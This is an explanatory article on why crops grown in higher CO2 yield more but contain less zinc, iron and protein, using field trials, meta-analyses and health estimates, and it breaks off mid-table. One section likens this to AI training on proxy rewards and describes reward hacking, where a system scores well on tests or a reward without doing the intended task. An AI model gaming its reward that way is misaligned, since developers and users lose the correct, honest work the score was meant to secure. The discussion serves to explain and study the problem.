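# Why crops grown in higher CO2 yield more but contain less zinc, iron and protein, and what this suggests about training AI on proxy measures

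## What do yield figures and AI reward scores leave out?

Yield, the mass of harvested crop per unit of land, is the usual measure of how much food a field produces. Wheat, rice and many other crops yield more in air with more carbon dioxide (CO2), but their grain then tends to contain less zinc, iron and protein per kilogram. Yield figures leave out this loss because they measure only mass. *CO2 Fertilization in Plants from Physiological Mechanisms to Sustainable Deployment* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls yield alone an incomplete measure of food production when the composition of the food also changes.

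Atmospheric CO2 rose from about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation to 420 ppm in 2023, according to *Elevated CO2 and the hidden hunger crisis* (Raju, Kookal and colleagues, 2026), which cites an intermediate emissions scenario that reaches 550 ppm by 2050.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They train a system to raise a score that measures only part of what they want, and the rest can get worse as the score rises.

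### Yield, concentration and total content

Yield, concentration and total content are easy to confuse. Yield is kilograms of grain per hectare. Concentration is the amount of a nutrient per unit mass of food, such as milligrams of zinc per kilogram of grain. Total content is the amount of the nutrient in the whole harvest, which is yield times concentration. The invented figures below show one hectare of wheat in ordinary air and two ways it might respond to extra CO2.

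| | Yield (kg) | Zinc concentration (mg per kg) | Total zinc (g) | Zinc in 400 g of grain (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air | 5,000 | 30 | 150 | 12.0 |
| Extra CO2, large yield gain | 6,000 | 27 | 162 | 10.8 |
| Extra CO2, small yield gain | 5,250 | 27 | 142 | 10.8 |

With the large yield gain, the hectare produces more zinc than before, but anyone who eats 400 grams of its grain a day gets a tenth less. Zinc concentration fell because the amount of grain grew faster than the amount of zinc, which is called dilution. With the small yield gain, total zinc falls too, so dilution cannot be the full explanation and the plants must have put less zinc into the grain. When concentration drops by 10%, yield has to rise by just over 11% to keep total zinc unchanged. Yield alone cannot distinguish the two cases because it rises in both, which is why Xia and colleagues want crop assessments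 to report concentration and total nutrient yield together.

Yield is reported more often than mineral content partly because it is much easier to measure. A farmer only has to weigh the harvest, but to measure zinc, a laboratory has to dry and grind the grain, digest it in acid and measure the light that the dissolved elements emit in a very hot plasma. The results can also be noisy. *Hidden shift of the ionome of plants exposed to elevated CO2* (Loladze, 2014) reports that when 39 laboratories analysed samples of the same plant tissue, their results varied by 6.5% for nitrogen, 13% for phosphorus and calcium, and 130% for sodium. Mineral concentrations also differ a good deal from plant to plant. By Loladze's calculation, an experiment with the usual three to five samples per treatment has only a 6–10% chance of detecting a real 5% decline, so researchers can miss a small loss for years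 even when they are looking for it.

### Why concentration matters to people with enough to eat

People eat until they have had enough or can't afford more. A bigger harvest of slightly less nutritious grain may well help those who are short of calories. It is a problem for people who already get enough calories, mostly from a staple such as rice or wheat. They have no reason to eat more of it, so their zinc intake depends on the concentration in the grain and hardly at all on how much the field produced.

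Hidden hunger is a chronic lack of essential vitamins and minerals. It can affect people who eat enough calories, and it often has no obvious signs. According to Raju and colleagues, zinc deficiency impairs children's cognitive and motor development, iron deficiency reduces people's capacity for physical work, and both weaken immunity. *Multiplying the efficiency and impact of biofortification through metabolic engineering* attributes hidden hunger mainly to diets that provide plenty of energy from cheap staples but include little of the more expensive vegetables, fruit, pulses and animal products.

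Estimates of how many people lack micronutrients vary with the method. Friesen, Free and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large-scale food fortification programmes on micronutrient inadequacies*, cite a figure of 372 million preschool children and 1.2 billion women of reproductive age who lack at least one of iron, zinc, folate and vitamin A. For zinc alone, Wessells, Manger and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory large-scale food fortification programmes*, used national food supplies to estimate that 1.13 billion people, 15% of the world's population, take in too little. Many of those at risk depend on the affected crops. *How elevated CO2 affects our nutrition in rice* reports that roughly 2 billion people get 60% of their dietary zinc or iron from legumes and grains such as wheat and rice.

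Loladze used a thought experiment to estimate how much weight people might gain if they ate more to make up the shortfall. If every plant food lost 5% of its minerals, a person would need to eat about 5.3% more to get the same amount. A mathematical model of metabolism predicts that an average, moderately active American woman who did this would gain 4.8 kilograms over three years. The calculation assumes that people would compensate this way, but the evidence Loladze offers for that comes from plant-eating animals, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

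Fortification, the addition of nutrients to foods during processing, makes people's nutrient intake depend less on what the grain itself contains. Friesen and colleagues estimate that current programmes prevent inadequate iron intake in 1.4 billion people but inadequate zinc intake in only 338 million. The grain's own zinc content therefore still matters a great deal.

Zinc per kilogram is a better guide to nourishment than yield, but it leaves out how much of that zinc the body absorbs, which is what matters. Grain contains phytic acid, which hinders zinc absorption, so the body may absorb different amounts from two loaves with equal zinc.

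### How researchers raise the CO2 around a field crop

How much a crop gains from extra CO2 depends on its type of photosynthesis. Wheat, rice, soybeans and most other plants are C3 plants, which capture CO2 with an enzyme called Rubisco. Rubisco also reacts with oxygen, which makes the plant lose some of the carbon it has captured. More CO2 in the leaf speeds up carbon capture and reduces the reaction with oxygen. C4 plants such as maize and sorghum first bind CO2 into a four-carbon acid, then release it in the inner cells where Rubisco sits. Their Rubisco already works in CO2-rich surroundings, so further CO2 adds little. Ainsworth, Sanz-Saez and Leisner (2025), in *Crops and rising atmospheric CO2*, used leaf measurements to estimate that the rise in CO2 between 1960 and 2024 increased photosynthesis in bright light by about 35% in wheat, 18% in soybean and 5% in maize.

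Comparing C3 and C4 crops can test whether faster carbon capture dilutes the nutrients. If it does, C4 crops should lose less of them than C3 crops.

Early experiments grew plants in closed chambers or glasshouses, often in pots. Pots restrict the roots, and enclosures alter light, wind and humidity, so the results might reflect these conditions as much as the CO2. Free-air CO2 enrichment (FACE) experiments avoid both by releasing the gas over plots in an open field and comparing them with untreated plots. *Atmospheric CO2 data from the Australian Grains Free Air CO2 Enrichment (AGFACE)* (Mollah and Fitzgerald, 2022) describes how this worked at sites in Victoria, Australia, between 2007 and 2017.

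Each treated plot lay inside an octagon of steel tubes, up to 16 metres across and open to the sky. The tubes ran 15 centimetres above the crop. Pure CO2 left them through tiny laser-drilled holes on the upwind side, and the wind carried it across the plot. A gas analyser at the centre measured the concentration every second. A controller used that reading and the wind speed and direction to adjust a valve for each of the eight sides, with a target of 550 ppm. The gas flowed only from sunrise to sunset, because crops do not photosynthesise at night and CO2 is expensive. The untreated plots stayed at the outdoor level, which rose from 384 to 407 ppm during the project. The team kept the rings at least five and a half ring diameters apart so that stray gas would not reach the untreated plots.

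Other sites follow the same plan with different settings. The 2023 and 2024 wheat trials in Braunschweig, Germany, described in *Assessing the effect of elevated CO2 on wheat leaf rust severity*, paired four rings enriched to a target of 600 ppm CO2 with four untreated rings.

*Impacts of elevated atmospheric CO2 on nutrient content of important food crops* (Dietterich, Zanobetti and colleagues, 2015) reports data on 41 cultivars of six crops from experiments of this kind. Each experiment is a matched comparison, meaning that the treated and untreated samples grew under conditions that differed only in the factor under study, CO2. If the zinc differs consistently between the two sets of plots, weather, soil and seed cannot easily account for it.

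One weakness of FACE is that gusts make the CO2 concentration vary. In a few sample readings from 2008 that Mollah and Fitzgerald print, the one-minute averages range from 546 to 613 ppm. The equipment is also expensive, so there are few sites and few plots at each, and Xia and colleagues warn that this limits how far the results generalise. They still give FACE more weight than chambers on the size of effects in the field, which seems right.

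### How a reward trains an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, generates text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of documents. That alone doesn't make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further, and much of this later training uses a reward, which is a numerical score for how good an output was. The model repeatedly produces several answers to a request, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This general method is called reinforcement learning.

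Ideally, the reward score would measure the true objective, which is what the developers want, such as answers that are correct, honest, safe and useful to the person asking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that people's real preferences are costly to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that nobody has a simple formula for truthfulness or safety. Developers therefore train on a proxy, a measure that stands in for the true objective.

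One common proxy is a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences usually take the form of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted choice:

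P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers train reward models because the models can then score any number of new answers without a human reader.

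But the recorded choices don't include the readers' reasons. If readers picked some answers partly because they sounded authoritative, the reward model will give higher scores for sounding authoritative. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and says training against it needs some restraint. The usual restraint is a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version.

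In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code through tests. This is safer in one respect, because the score does not depend on anyone's taste, but it still leaves out anything the checker does not test. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it, so a lucky guess scores as well as a valid derivation. Yield figures have the same limitation, since two harvests of 6,000 kilograms count as equal even if one contains less zinc.

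### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and omitted properties

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. His original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. All of them involve optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects or changes things to raise the proxy.

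In AI the best-known result is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives experimenters a way to count hacks. A model learns to write programs and its reward comes from one set of tests, while the experimenters keep a better set out of the training. A program that scores high on the training tests and low on the better ones counts as a hack. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, reports that experienced developers have come to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

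An omitted property is something that matters to the true objective but that the proxy does not measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. If the reward depends only on how fast the robot cleans, and a vase stands in its path, the robot may knock the vase over to save time. By rewarding only one aspect of the room, the designers in effect give the others no value, although they never meant to. The same robot could also earn its reward by covering a mess with something it can't see through. That would be reward hacking, because the robot would score well without cleaning the floor, whereas the robot that breaks the vase does clean it.

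The crop result resembles the broken vase. The extra kilograms are real, nobody has tampered with the scale, and zinc is the omitted property. What the FACE experiments lack is anything that pushes on yield. The researchers change the air, the plants respond, and both the yield and the zinc shift as a result. No process in the field tries out variations and keeps the ones that weigh more, whereas AI training does almost exactly that with its score. (Plant breeders do select for yield, but that is a separate kind of evidence.)

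The first question is whether the crop result is a pattern that can be checked. That would require a gain in the measured output, a separately measured loss in a property the measure omits, and a mechanism that predicts where the loss should be large and where it should be small. If the result meets these conditions, the second question is whether the pattern still applies when a training process optimises a system for the measure itself.

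## What did field experiments with raised CO2 find?

Wheat, rice, soybeans and field peas grown outdoors at about 550 ppm of CO2 contain roughly 3–9% less zinc and 4–5% less iron than the same varieties grown in ordinary air. Wheat and rice also contain less protein. Researchers saw signs of this in the 1990s but only established it in 2014, because early experiments disagreed and most were too small to detect a change of this size.

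### Why early experiments disagreed

In the 1990s several research groups grew wheat, barley and rice in controlled chambers and found that raising the CO2 reduced the zinc, iron and protein in the grain. Seneweera and Conroy, who in 1997 were the first to report lower iron and zinc in rice, warned that the change could harm people in developing countries. Lieffering and colleagues looked for the same loss in rice from four free-air CO2 enrichment (FACE) paddies in Japan. They reported in 2004 that the grain contained less nitrogen but that none of the minerals had declined. They suspected that the earlier losses came from growing plants in pots, where roots have little soil to draw on. In a field, they argued, roots could spread and take up enough extra minerals to match the extra growth.

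This was a reasonable objection, but other field results soon went against it. Loladze points out that two further FACE studies of rice, both in China, did find altered mineral concentrations. *Increasing CO2 threatens human nutrition* (Myers, Zanobetti and colleagues, 2014) reports that most studies of soybeans, sorghum, potatoes, wheat and barley measured lower mineral concentrations under extra CO2, but the differences could have arisen by chance, except for iron in one wheat study.

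Experiments usually took three to five samples per treatment, which was too few to reliably detect declines in minerals. Mineral concentrations in a plant tissue can have a standard deviation of 25%. By the standard formula, an experiment with that much variation would need nearly 400 samples per treatment for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% decline, but only about 45 for a 15% decline. This helps explain why researchers had established the decline in nitrogen by the end of the 1990s. Nitrogen falls by around 15%, laboratories measure it more precisely than most minerals, and researchers had far more data on it.

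Pooling the results of many studies in a meta-analysis can overcome the problem of small samples, but only if enough data are kept together. Duval and colleagues split 56 CO2 studies into 67 cases, such as zinc in stems or iron in trees. They found no significant change in 47 cases and no clear pattern in the other 20. They concluded that CO2 had no general effect on nutrient concentrations in crop grains, where only sulphur had declined. Loladze checked the cases in which a mineral had apparently increased and found that each had a sample size of two, four or five. Failing to find a loss in groups that small is weak evidence that there was none.

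### The 2014 field measurements

Myers and colleagues obtained new measurements of the edible parts of six crops from seven FACE locations in Australia, Japan and the United States. The crops grew between 1998 and 2010 and covered 41 genotypes, or genetically distinct lines. The enriched plots had 546–586 ppm of CO2 and the untreated plots 363–386 ppm. This gave the team more than ten times as much FACE data on zinc and iron as all earlier publications combined. (Dietterich and colleagues published the underlying data a year later.)

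Each data point compared two averages. For example, the team averaged the zinc concentration of one wheat variety over the plots with raised CO2, usually four, and did the same for the untreated plots. Both sets of plots had the same site, year, sowing date, water supply and amount of nitrogen fertiliser. The team reports 143 such comparisons, although the numbers it lists by crop add up to 138.

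For each comparison, the team divided the enriched value by the untreated value and took the natural logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm matters because a concentration can't fall by more than 100% but can rise without limit, so a plain average of percentages would lean towards increases. On the log scale, a halving and a doubling are the same size and cancel out. The team then estimated an average change for each crop, using a model that gave each comparison its own baseline nutrient level, and converted the results back into percentages.

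The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets to show how precise each average is. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

| Crop | Type | Comparisons | Zinc (%) | Iron (%) | Protein (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | C3 grass | 64 | −9.3 (−12.7 to −5.9) | −5.1 (−6.5 to −3.7) | −6.3 (−7.5 to −5.2) |
| Rice | C3 grass | 31 | −3.3 (−5.0 to −1.7) | −5.2 (−7.6 to −2.9) | −7.8 (−8.9 to −6.8) |
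| Field peas | C3 legume | 10 | −6.8 (−9.8 to −3.8) | −4.1 (−6.7 to −1.4) | −2.1 (−4.0 to −0.1) |
| Soybeans | C3 legume | 25 | −5.1 (−6.4 to −3.9) | −4.1 (−5.8 to −2.5) | +0.5 (−0.4 to +1.3) |
| Maize | C4 grass | 4 | −5.2 (−10.7 to +0.6) | −5.8 (−10.9 to −0.3) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.5) |
| Sorghum | C4 grass | 4 | −1.3 (−6.2 to +3.8) | +1.6 (−5.8 to +9.7) | 0.0 (−4.9 to +5.2) |

Zinc and iron fell in all four C3 crops, and the confidence intervals all exclude zero. Protein fell clearly in wheat and rice, slightly in peas and not at all in soybeans. The laboratory estimated protein indirectly, by measuring nitrogen and multiplying it by 5.36.

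The C4 rows are much harder to interpret. Maize and sorghum have four comparisons each, and all the maize came from a single season. The best estimate for zinc in maize, −5.2%, is almost the same as for soybeans, but the maize interval is wide enough to include zero, so the data are consistent with either a loss like that of soybeans or no loss. Myers and colleagues describe C4 crops as seeming less affected, which is a fair summary of the sorghum results but not of the maize results.

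They also measured phytate, a compound in grain that hinders zinc absorption. If phytate fell along with zinc, people might absorb a larger share of the remaining zinc. Phytate fell significantly only in wheat, by 4.2%, a little under half the fall in zinc. People who eat wheat may therefore lose somewhat less usable zinc than the table suggests.

Adding results from earlier publications hardly changed the estimates. With chamber studies included, the fall in wheat zinc was 9.1% instead of 9.3%. Barley, which appeared only in the earlier studies, lost 13.6% of its zinc and 15.0% of its protein, although these figures come from just six comparisons.

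The team treated all comparisons as independent, but the 64 wheat comparisons come from two Australian sites and the 31 rice comparisons from two Japanese ones. Varieties at the same site share soil and weather, so the intervals are probably too narrow. This could make the exact size of the loss in wheat less certain, but it is unlikely to explain why zinc and iron fell in four C3 crops on three continents.

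### Does the loss depend on pots and chambers?

Loladze's meta-analysis, also from 2014, drew on published studies, so its data were mostly different. It covered 7,761 observations of 130 species and cultivars, including leaves as well as edible parts. Concentrations of 25 minerals fell by an average of 8% in C3 plants. The average drop was 6.4% in edible parts, 7.6% in wheat grain and 7.2% in rice grain.

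These data allow a direct check of the suspicion about pots. In FACE studies minerals fell by 6.1% on average, and in all other studies by 8.7%. The loss therefore appears in open fields too. It was somewhat larger outside FACE, but those studies also used more CO2, 732 ppm on average against 560 ppm, so the difference need not have anything to do with pots. The average also fell in both temperate and tropical regions, and at every FACE and open-top chamber centre except three small ones in Bangladesh, Japan and the United Kingdom. (An open-top chamber has transparent walls and no roof.)

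Publication bias could still have inflated these averages, since losses may be easier to publish than null results. Al-Hadeethi, Li and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Assessment of grain quality in terms of functional group response*, using 542 observations of wheat, rice, soybeans, peas and maize. They found a medium level of bias, but allowing for it changed neither the direction nor the significance of the results. Their test for bias is more useful than their averages, which are only partly a separate confirmation because they built on data that Dietterich and colleagues had released. Myers and colleagues measured their own samples, so their results did not depend on what others had chosen to publish.

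### Putting experiments on a common CO2 scale

Experiments raise CO2 by different amounts, say from 360 to 550 ppm in one and from 410 to 800 ppm in another, so averaging their results mixes small and large doses. In *CO2 Rise Directly Impairs Crop Nutritional Quality*, ter Haar, van Bodegom and Scherer (2025) therefore converted every result to the same rise, from 350 to 550 ppm. Their data set is the largest so far for edible plant parts, with 29,524 observation pairs from 109 articles, covering 43 crops and 32 nutrients and related substances. It includes data from Loladze and from Dietterich and colleagues, but about 70% of the pairs came from a new search.

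The conversion draws a straight line through the two measured points. Suppose a trial finds 30 mg of zinc per kilogram at 380 ppm and 27.3 mg at 680 ppm, a fall of 9%. Zinc has dropped by 2.7 mg over 300 ppm, or 0.009 mg for each additional ppm. On that line, the grain would contain 30.27 mg at 350 ppm and 28.47 mg at 550 ppm, so the standardised fall is 5.9%. In general, if A is the untreated CO2 level, E the enriched level and Δ the measured change as a fraction (here −0.09), the standardised log ratio is:

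ln [ (E − A + Δ(550 − A)) / (E − A + Δ(350 − A)) ]

The method works well only if nutrients decline in roughly a straight line as CO2 rises. ter Haar and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this for the range in question. They add that if the decline levels off at high CO2, their method understates the loss. In the example, if zinc had reached 27.3 mg at 550 ppm and then stayed there, the actual fall would be at least 9%, but the method would report 5.9%. If nutrients instead hardly change until CO2 gets very high and then drop quickly, the method overstates the loss at 550 ppm. The lower end of the scale also involves some guesswork, because the untreated plots averaged 386.5 ppm and few results reach down to 350 ppm.

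The decline may be steep at first, though the evidence for this is one experiment, and individual experiments on minerals have misled people before. *Responses of wheat and rice grain mineral quality to elevated carbon dioxide* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that most elements in the grain fell by 4.2–20.1% when CO2 over a rice and wheat rotation was raised from 410 to only 500 ppm for two years. The 20.1% fall is far larger than the pooled results would predict for a rise of 90 ppm.

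After standardising, ter Haar and colleagues found an average change of −3.2% across all nutrients, with an interval from −3.4% to −3.0%. That average is not much use for judging a diet because it combines zinc with elements such as rubidium, which rose by about 32%. Of the nutrients with enough data, 77% declined and 15% increased. Zinc in C3 plants fell by 7.1%, the largest decline of any nutrient in that group. Chickpeas lost far more of their zinc, 37.5%, but they account for only 0.5% of the entries.

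C4 plants showed no significant change when all nutrients were averaged, but in C4 grasses nitrogen and zinc fell and boron rose. C4 crops therefore seem to lose less of their nutrients than C3 crops, as one would expect if faster carbon capture contributes to the loss. The evidence is thin, because C4 plants account for only 3.5% of the observations, and maize, one of the world's main sources of calories, accounts for less than 1%.

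Outdoor experiments showed an average decline about three times as large as indoor ones, and plants in fields lost more than plants in pots. This is the reverse of what Lieffering and colleagues had suspected, and it seems safe to conclude that pots did not cause the loss. But it doesn't prove that chambers hide the loss. Different researchers grew different crops and varieties indoors and outdoors, and ter Haar and colleagues warn against reading the contrast too literally. The straight-line conversion could also explain part of the difference. Experiments outside FACE have tended to use more CO2, and if the decline levels off, the conversion shrinks their results too much.

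If the straight-line assumption is right, nearly 38% of the change expected between 350 and 550 ppm of CO2 has already happened, because the air now contains 425 ppm. Grain from the untreated plots in a recent trial would then have already lost some of its zinc, so comparing it with grain from the treated plots measures only the further loss.

### The apparent rise in lead

ter Haar and colleagues also report that lead in crops rose by 29.3%, with an interval from 15.1% to 45.8%. In wheat alone the figure was as high as 170%. If this were right, it would arguably be a more alarming finding than the loss of zinc, because lead is toxic.

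But the lead result rests on very little data, about 0.3% of the database, or roughly 16 of its 5,324 entries. The researchers calculated a statistical power of 0.12, meaning a 12% chance of detecting a real change of 5%. For wheat alone the power was 0.06. They argue that a result that is significant despite low power implies a very strong effect.

That argument holds only if the confidence interval can be trusted. Ter Haar and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the existing entries 10,000 times and measuring how much the average varies. With few entries, the samples repeat the same few values, and the interval can come out too narrow. Loladze had criticised this problem in the work of Duval and colleagues, and had also warned that significant results from low-powered tests are more likely to be false. Ter Haar and colleagues left lead out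 of their main results and wrote that they had too little data to analyse toxic elements. The lead figure is a good reason to test more grain for lead, but it is not yet enough evidence to count a change in lead among the known effects of CO2.

### How much more the fields produced

In *30 years of free-air carbon dioxide enrichment (FACE)*, Ainsworth and Long (2021) combined 186 studies of 18 C3 crops and found that about 200 ppm of extra CO2 raised yield by around 18% in unstressed plants. Legumes and root crops gained more, and cereals less. Nitrogen shortage cut the average gain to 10%, and warming of about 2°C cut it by a similar amount. Extra CO2 raised the yields of maize and sorghum only in drought.

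These figures allow an estimate of how the total zinc in a wheat harvest changes. With zinc concentration 9.3% lower, yield must rise by about 10.3% to keep the total unchanged. If wheat yield rose by the full 18%, a hectare would produce 7% more zinc than before. If it rose by 10%, the total would stay almost the same. Cereals gain less than the average crop, so the total for wheat probably changes only slightly, and could go up or down. This estimate is rough because the yields and zinc concentrations come from different sets of trials, and a proper answer would need both from the same plots.

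So extra CO2 does not generally reduce the total zinc in a harvest. A country that measured only total wheat, or even total zinc, might not notice that each kilogram of wheat contained less zinc.

### Vitamins in rice

Plants take zinc and iron from the soil but make vitamins themselves, so vitamins might not follow the same pattern. Chunwu Zhu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an international team measured them in a 2018 study of rice. They grew 18 varieties at FACE sites in China and Japan, with 568–590 ppm of CO2 in the enriched plots. The University of Washington's *Increasing CO2 levels reduce rice's nutritional value* lists the average losses: 17.1% for vitamin B1, 16.6% for B2, 12.7% for B5 and 30.3% for B9 (folate). Vitamin B6 did not change. Vitamin E rose by 14% on average, according to TABLE (2018), a website on debates about food.

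The same team found 10.3% less protein, 8% less iron and 5.1% less zinc. These losses are somewhat larger than those Myers and colleagues found in rice. Science News' *As CO2 increases, rice loses B vitamins and other nutrients* explains that the vitamin figures come only from the Chinese paddies, while the protein, iron and zinc figures also draw on the Japanese results. A 30% loss of folate would be serious, and other researchers ought to check it at other sites.

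Most people eat rice polished, after a mill has removed the outer layers, and polished rice differs markedly from brown rice in its mineral content. *How elevated CO2 affects our nutrition in rice* notes that all but one of the earlier studies of minerals had analysed brown rice. The percentage loss of minerals in the rice most people eat could therefore be larger or smaller than the field results suggest.

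### What the loss could mean for health

Smith and Myers (2018), in *Impact of anthropogenic CO2 emissions on global human nutrition*, estimated how many people would become deficient if crops changed as they did in the field trials. They calculated intakes of zinc, iron and protein from the amounts of 225 foods available to people of each age and sex in 151 countries, allowing for phytate's effect on zinc absorption. They then reduced the nutrients in the affected crops to the levels expected at 550 ppm CO2, kept diets the same, and used population projections for 2050 to count how many more people would fall below their requirements.

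A small loss of zinc can affect many people because intakes vary and some people get only just more than they need. About 57% of the world's dietary zinc comes from the affected crops. If those crops lost 7% of their zinc, the average diet would lose about 4%. In a country where the average zinc intake is 50% above the requirement and individual intakes have the standard deviation the two researchers assumed, 25% of the average, about 9% of people would start out below the requirement. A 4% cut in everyone's intake would raise that to about 11%.

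Smith and Myers estimate that 175 million more people worldwide, or 1.9% of the population, would become zinc deficient (uncertainty range 162–186 million) and 122 million more would become protein deficient (90–157 million). India accounts for about 50 million of the zinc cases and 38 million of the protein cases. Already, about 1.5 billion people get too little zinc and 662 million get too little protein, and many of them would become more deficient.

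For iron, they did not try to estimate new cases of deficiency, because iron absorption depends on illness, existing iron levels and what else is in a meal. Instead, they counted the people at risk, which came to 1.4 billion young children and women of childbearing age living in countries where anaemia already affects more than 20% of those groups and where diets would lose more than 4% of their iron.

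The model ignores any gain in yield, and this assumption matters a great deal. Smith and Myers defend it by arguing that heat, drought and extreme weather will probably cancel the gain, and that people who ate more grain to make up for the lost zinc would also take in more calories than they need. The calorie argument is convincing only for people who already eat enough.

The other assumption is that diets stay as they are. Rising incomes usually bring more meat and dairy, which supply zinc and protein and would offset some of the loss. The uncertainty ranges account for doubts about the nutrient content of food, current intakes and the response of each crop, but not for changes in diet. Smith and Myers say plainly that they meant to isolate the effect of CO2, not to predict the future burden of disease, and the 175 million should be read that way.

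Other researchers have estimated the harm in years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Ebi and Ziska (2018), in *Increases in atmospheric carbon dioxide*, discuss a projection by Weyant and colleagues of 125.8 million such years lost between 2015 and 2050 through infections, diarrhoea and anaemia, or about 3.5 million a year. By comparison, Smith and Myers estimate that existing zinc and iron deficiency led to the loss of roughly 58 million years of healthy life in 2015 alone. Smith and Myers (2019), in *Global Health Implications of Nutrient Changes in Rice Under High Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, extended the analysis to the B vitamins in rice, where a shortage of folate during pregnancy raises the risk of neural tube defects (malformations of the brain and spine). That projection is only as reliable as the vitamin results from China on which it is based.

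### Is the loss too small to matter?

A loss of a few per cent is arguably trivial next to the other things that determine how much zinc people get. Mineral concentrations can easily vary by 25% between soils and crop varieties without any change in CO2. A family that starts eating more beans or meat may gain more zinc than it loses to higher CO2.

Loladze answers that a small change can be important if it is global and lasts. He compares it to global warming. Local temperatures vary by tens of degrees, so researchers needed 14 million monthly records to measure a rise of 1.5°C since 1753, but that doesn't make the warming harmless. The comparison works well for people who buy flour. They eat wheat from many fields over a year, so differences between the fields largely average out, whereas extra CO2 lowers the zinc in wheat from nearly all of them. For a family that eats only what it grows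 on poor soil, the soil may well matter more than the CO2, but the CO2 still lowers the zinc by a further few per cent in grain that already has too little.

The objection is stronger for diets. Smith and Myers report that the share of people in China with inadequate zinc intake fell from 17% to 8% between 1990 and 2005. They estimate that CO2 at 550 ppm would add 1.4 percentage points to zinc deficiency there, so a similar improvement in diets would outweigh it several times over. In India the share rose from 28% to 31% over the same period. The projected effect of CO2 there is another 2.9 points, about equal to that rise.

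## Why does the grain contain less zinc, iron and protein?

With extra CO2, wheat and rice plants make more starch, but the amounts of zinc, iron and nitrogen that reach the grain usually don't increase as fast. This dilution probably explains much of the loss, but not all of it, because some nutrients fall far more than others and grain can lose nitrogen even where the harvest has hardly grown. Plant physiologists have proposed several other causes involving water flow, nitrate and the transport of minerals into the grain, but none fits all the evidence.

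### How much dilution could explain

Let y be the yield with extra CO2 divided by the yield without it, and let u be the same ratio for the total zinc in the harvest. The ratio of the two zinc concentrations is then

c = u / y

If yield rises by 18%, the average for C3 crops in FACE experiments, and total zinc stays the same, then c = 1 / 1.18 = 0.847, a fall of 15.3%. Myers and colleagues measured a fall of only 9.3% in wheat, so u = 1.18 × 0.907 = 1.07, the rough estimate of 7% more zinc per hectare given earlier. On these numbers, the wheat took up extra zinc, but not enough to match the extra grain.

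The 18% is an average for many crops, and wheat probably gains less. *Elevated CO2 has concurrent effects on leaf and grain metabolism* (Tcherkez, Ben Mariem and colleagues, 2020) gives wheat's average gain in FACE experiments as 10%. If uptake stayed fixed, a 10% gain would lower the concentration of every nutrient by 9.1%, almost exactly the fall in zinc. But iron fell by only 5.1% and protein by 6.3%. If 10% is about right for those fields, the plants must have put a few per cent more iron and nitrogen into the grain but no more zinc, and dilution doesn't explain why zinc differed from the other two.

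Wang and Liu (2021), in *Effects of Elevated CO2 and Heat on Wheat Grain Quality*, distinguish two versions of the idea. In biomass dilution, faster photosynthesis fills the plant with starch and sugars, which contain no nitrogen or minerals. Functional dilution concerns the balance between roots and leaves:

nitrogen concentration ∝ (root mass × absorption rate) / (leaf mass × photosynthesis rate)

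If photosynthesis speeds up by 20% and nothing else changes, the nitrogen concentration falls by a sixth. The plant could avoid this by growing more roots or absorbing nitrogen faster.

Hot weather while the grain is filling can produce the opposite effect. Heat slows the build-up of starch more than that of protein, so the grains are smaller but protein makes up a larger share of them. This supports the idea that the amount of starch affects the concentration of everything else in the grain.

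### Why dilution cannot be the only cause

Plants get carbon, hydrogen and oxygen from air and water, and almost everything else from the soil. If extra starch were the only change, the concentration of every soil nutrient should fall by about the same percentage. Myers and colleagues tested this by measuring additional elements in all their crops except wheat. The table shows the results for rice. Its last column shows how much the total amount of each nutrient in the harvest would have changed if yield had risen by 12%, the average gain for rice in FACE experiments that Wang and Liu cite.

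| Nutrient in rice | Change in concentration (%) | 95% confidence interval | Implied change in total amount (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | −10.6 | −13.8 to −7.1 | 0 |
| Sulphur | −7.8 | −8.8 to −6.8 | +3 |
| Protein | −7.8 | −8.9 to −6.8 | +3 |
| Manganese | −7.5 | −12.0 to −2.8 | +4 |
| Iron | −5.2 | −7.6 to −2.9 | +6 |
| Zinc | −3.3 | −5.0 to −1.7 | +8 |
| Phosphorus | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | +11 |
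| Magnesium | −0.9 | −2.3 to +0.6 | +11 |
| Potassium | +1.1 | −0.3 to +2.5 | +13 |
| Calcium | +2.0 | −0.8 to +4.9 | +14 |
| Boron | +5.1 | +1.9 to +8.4 | +18 |

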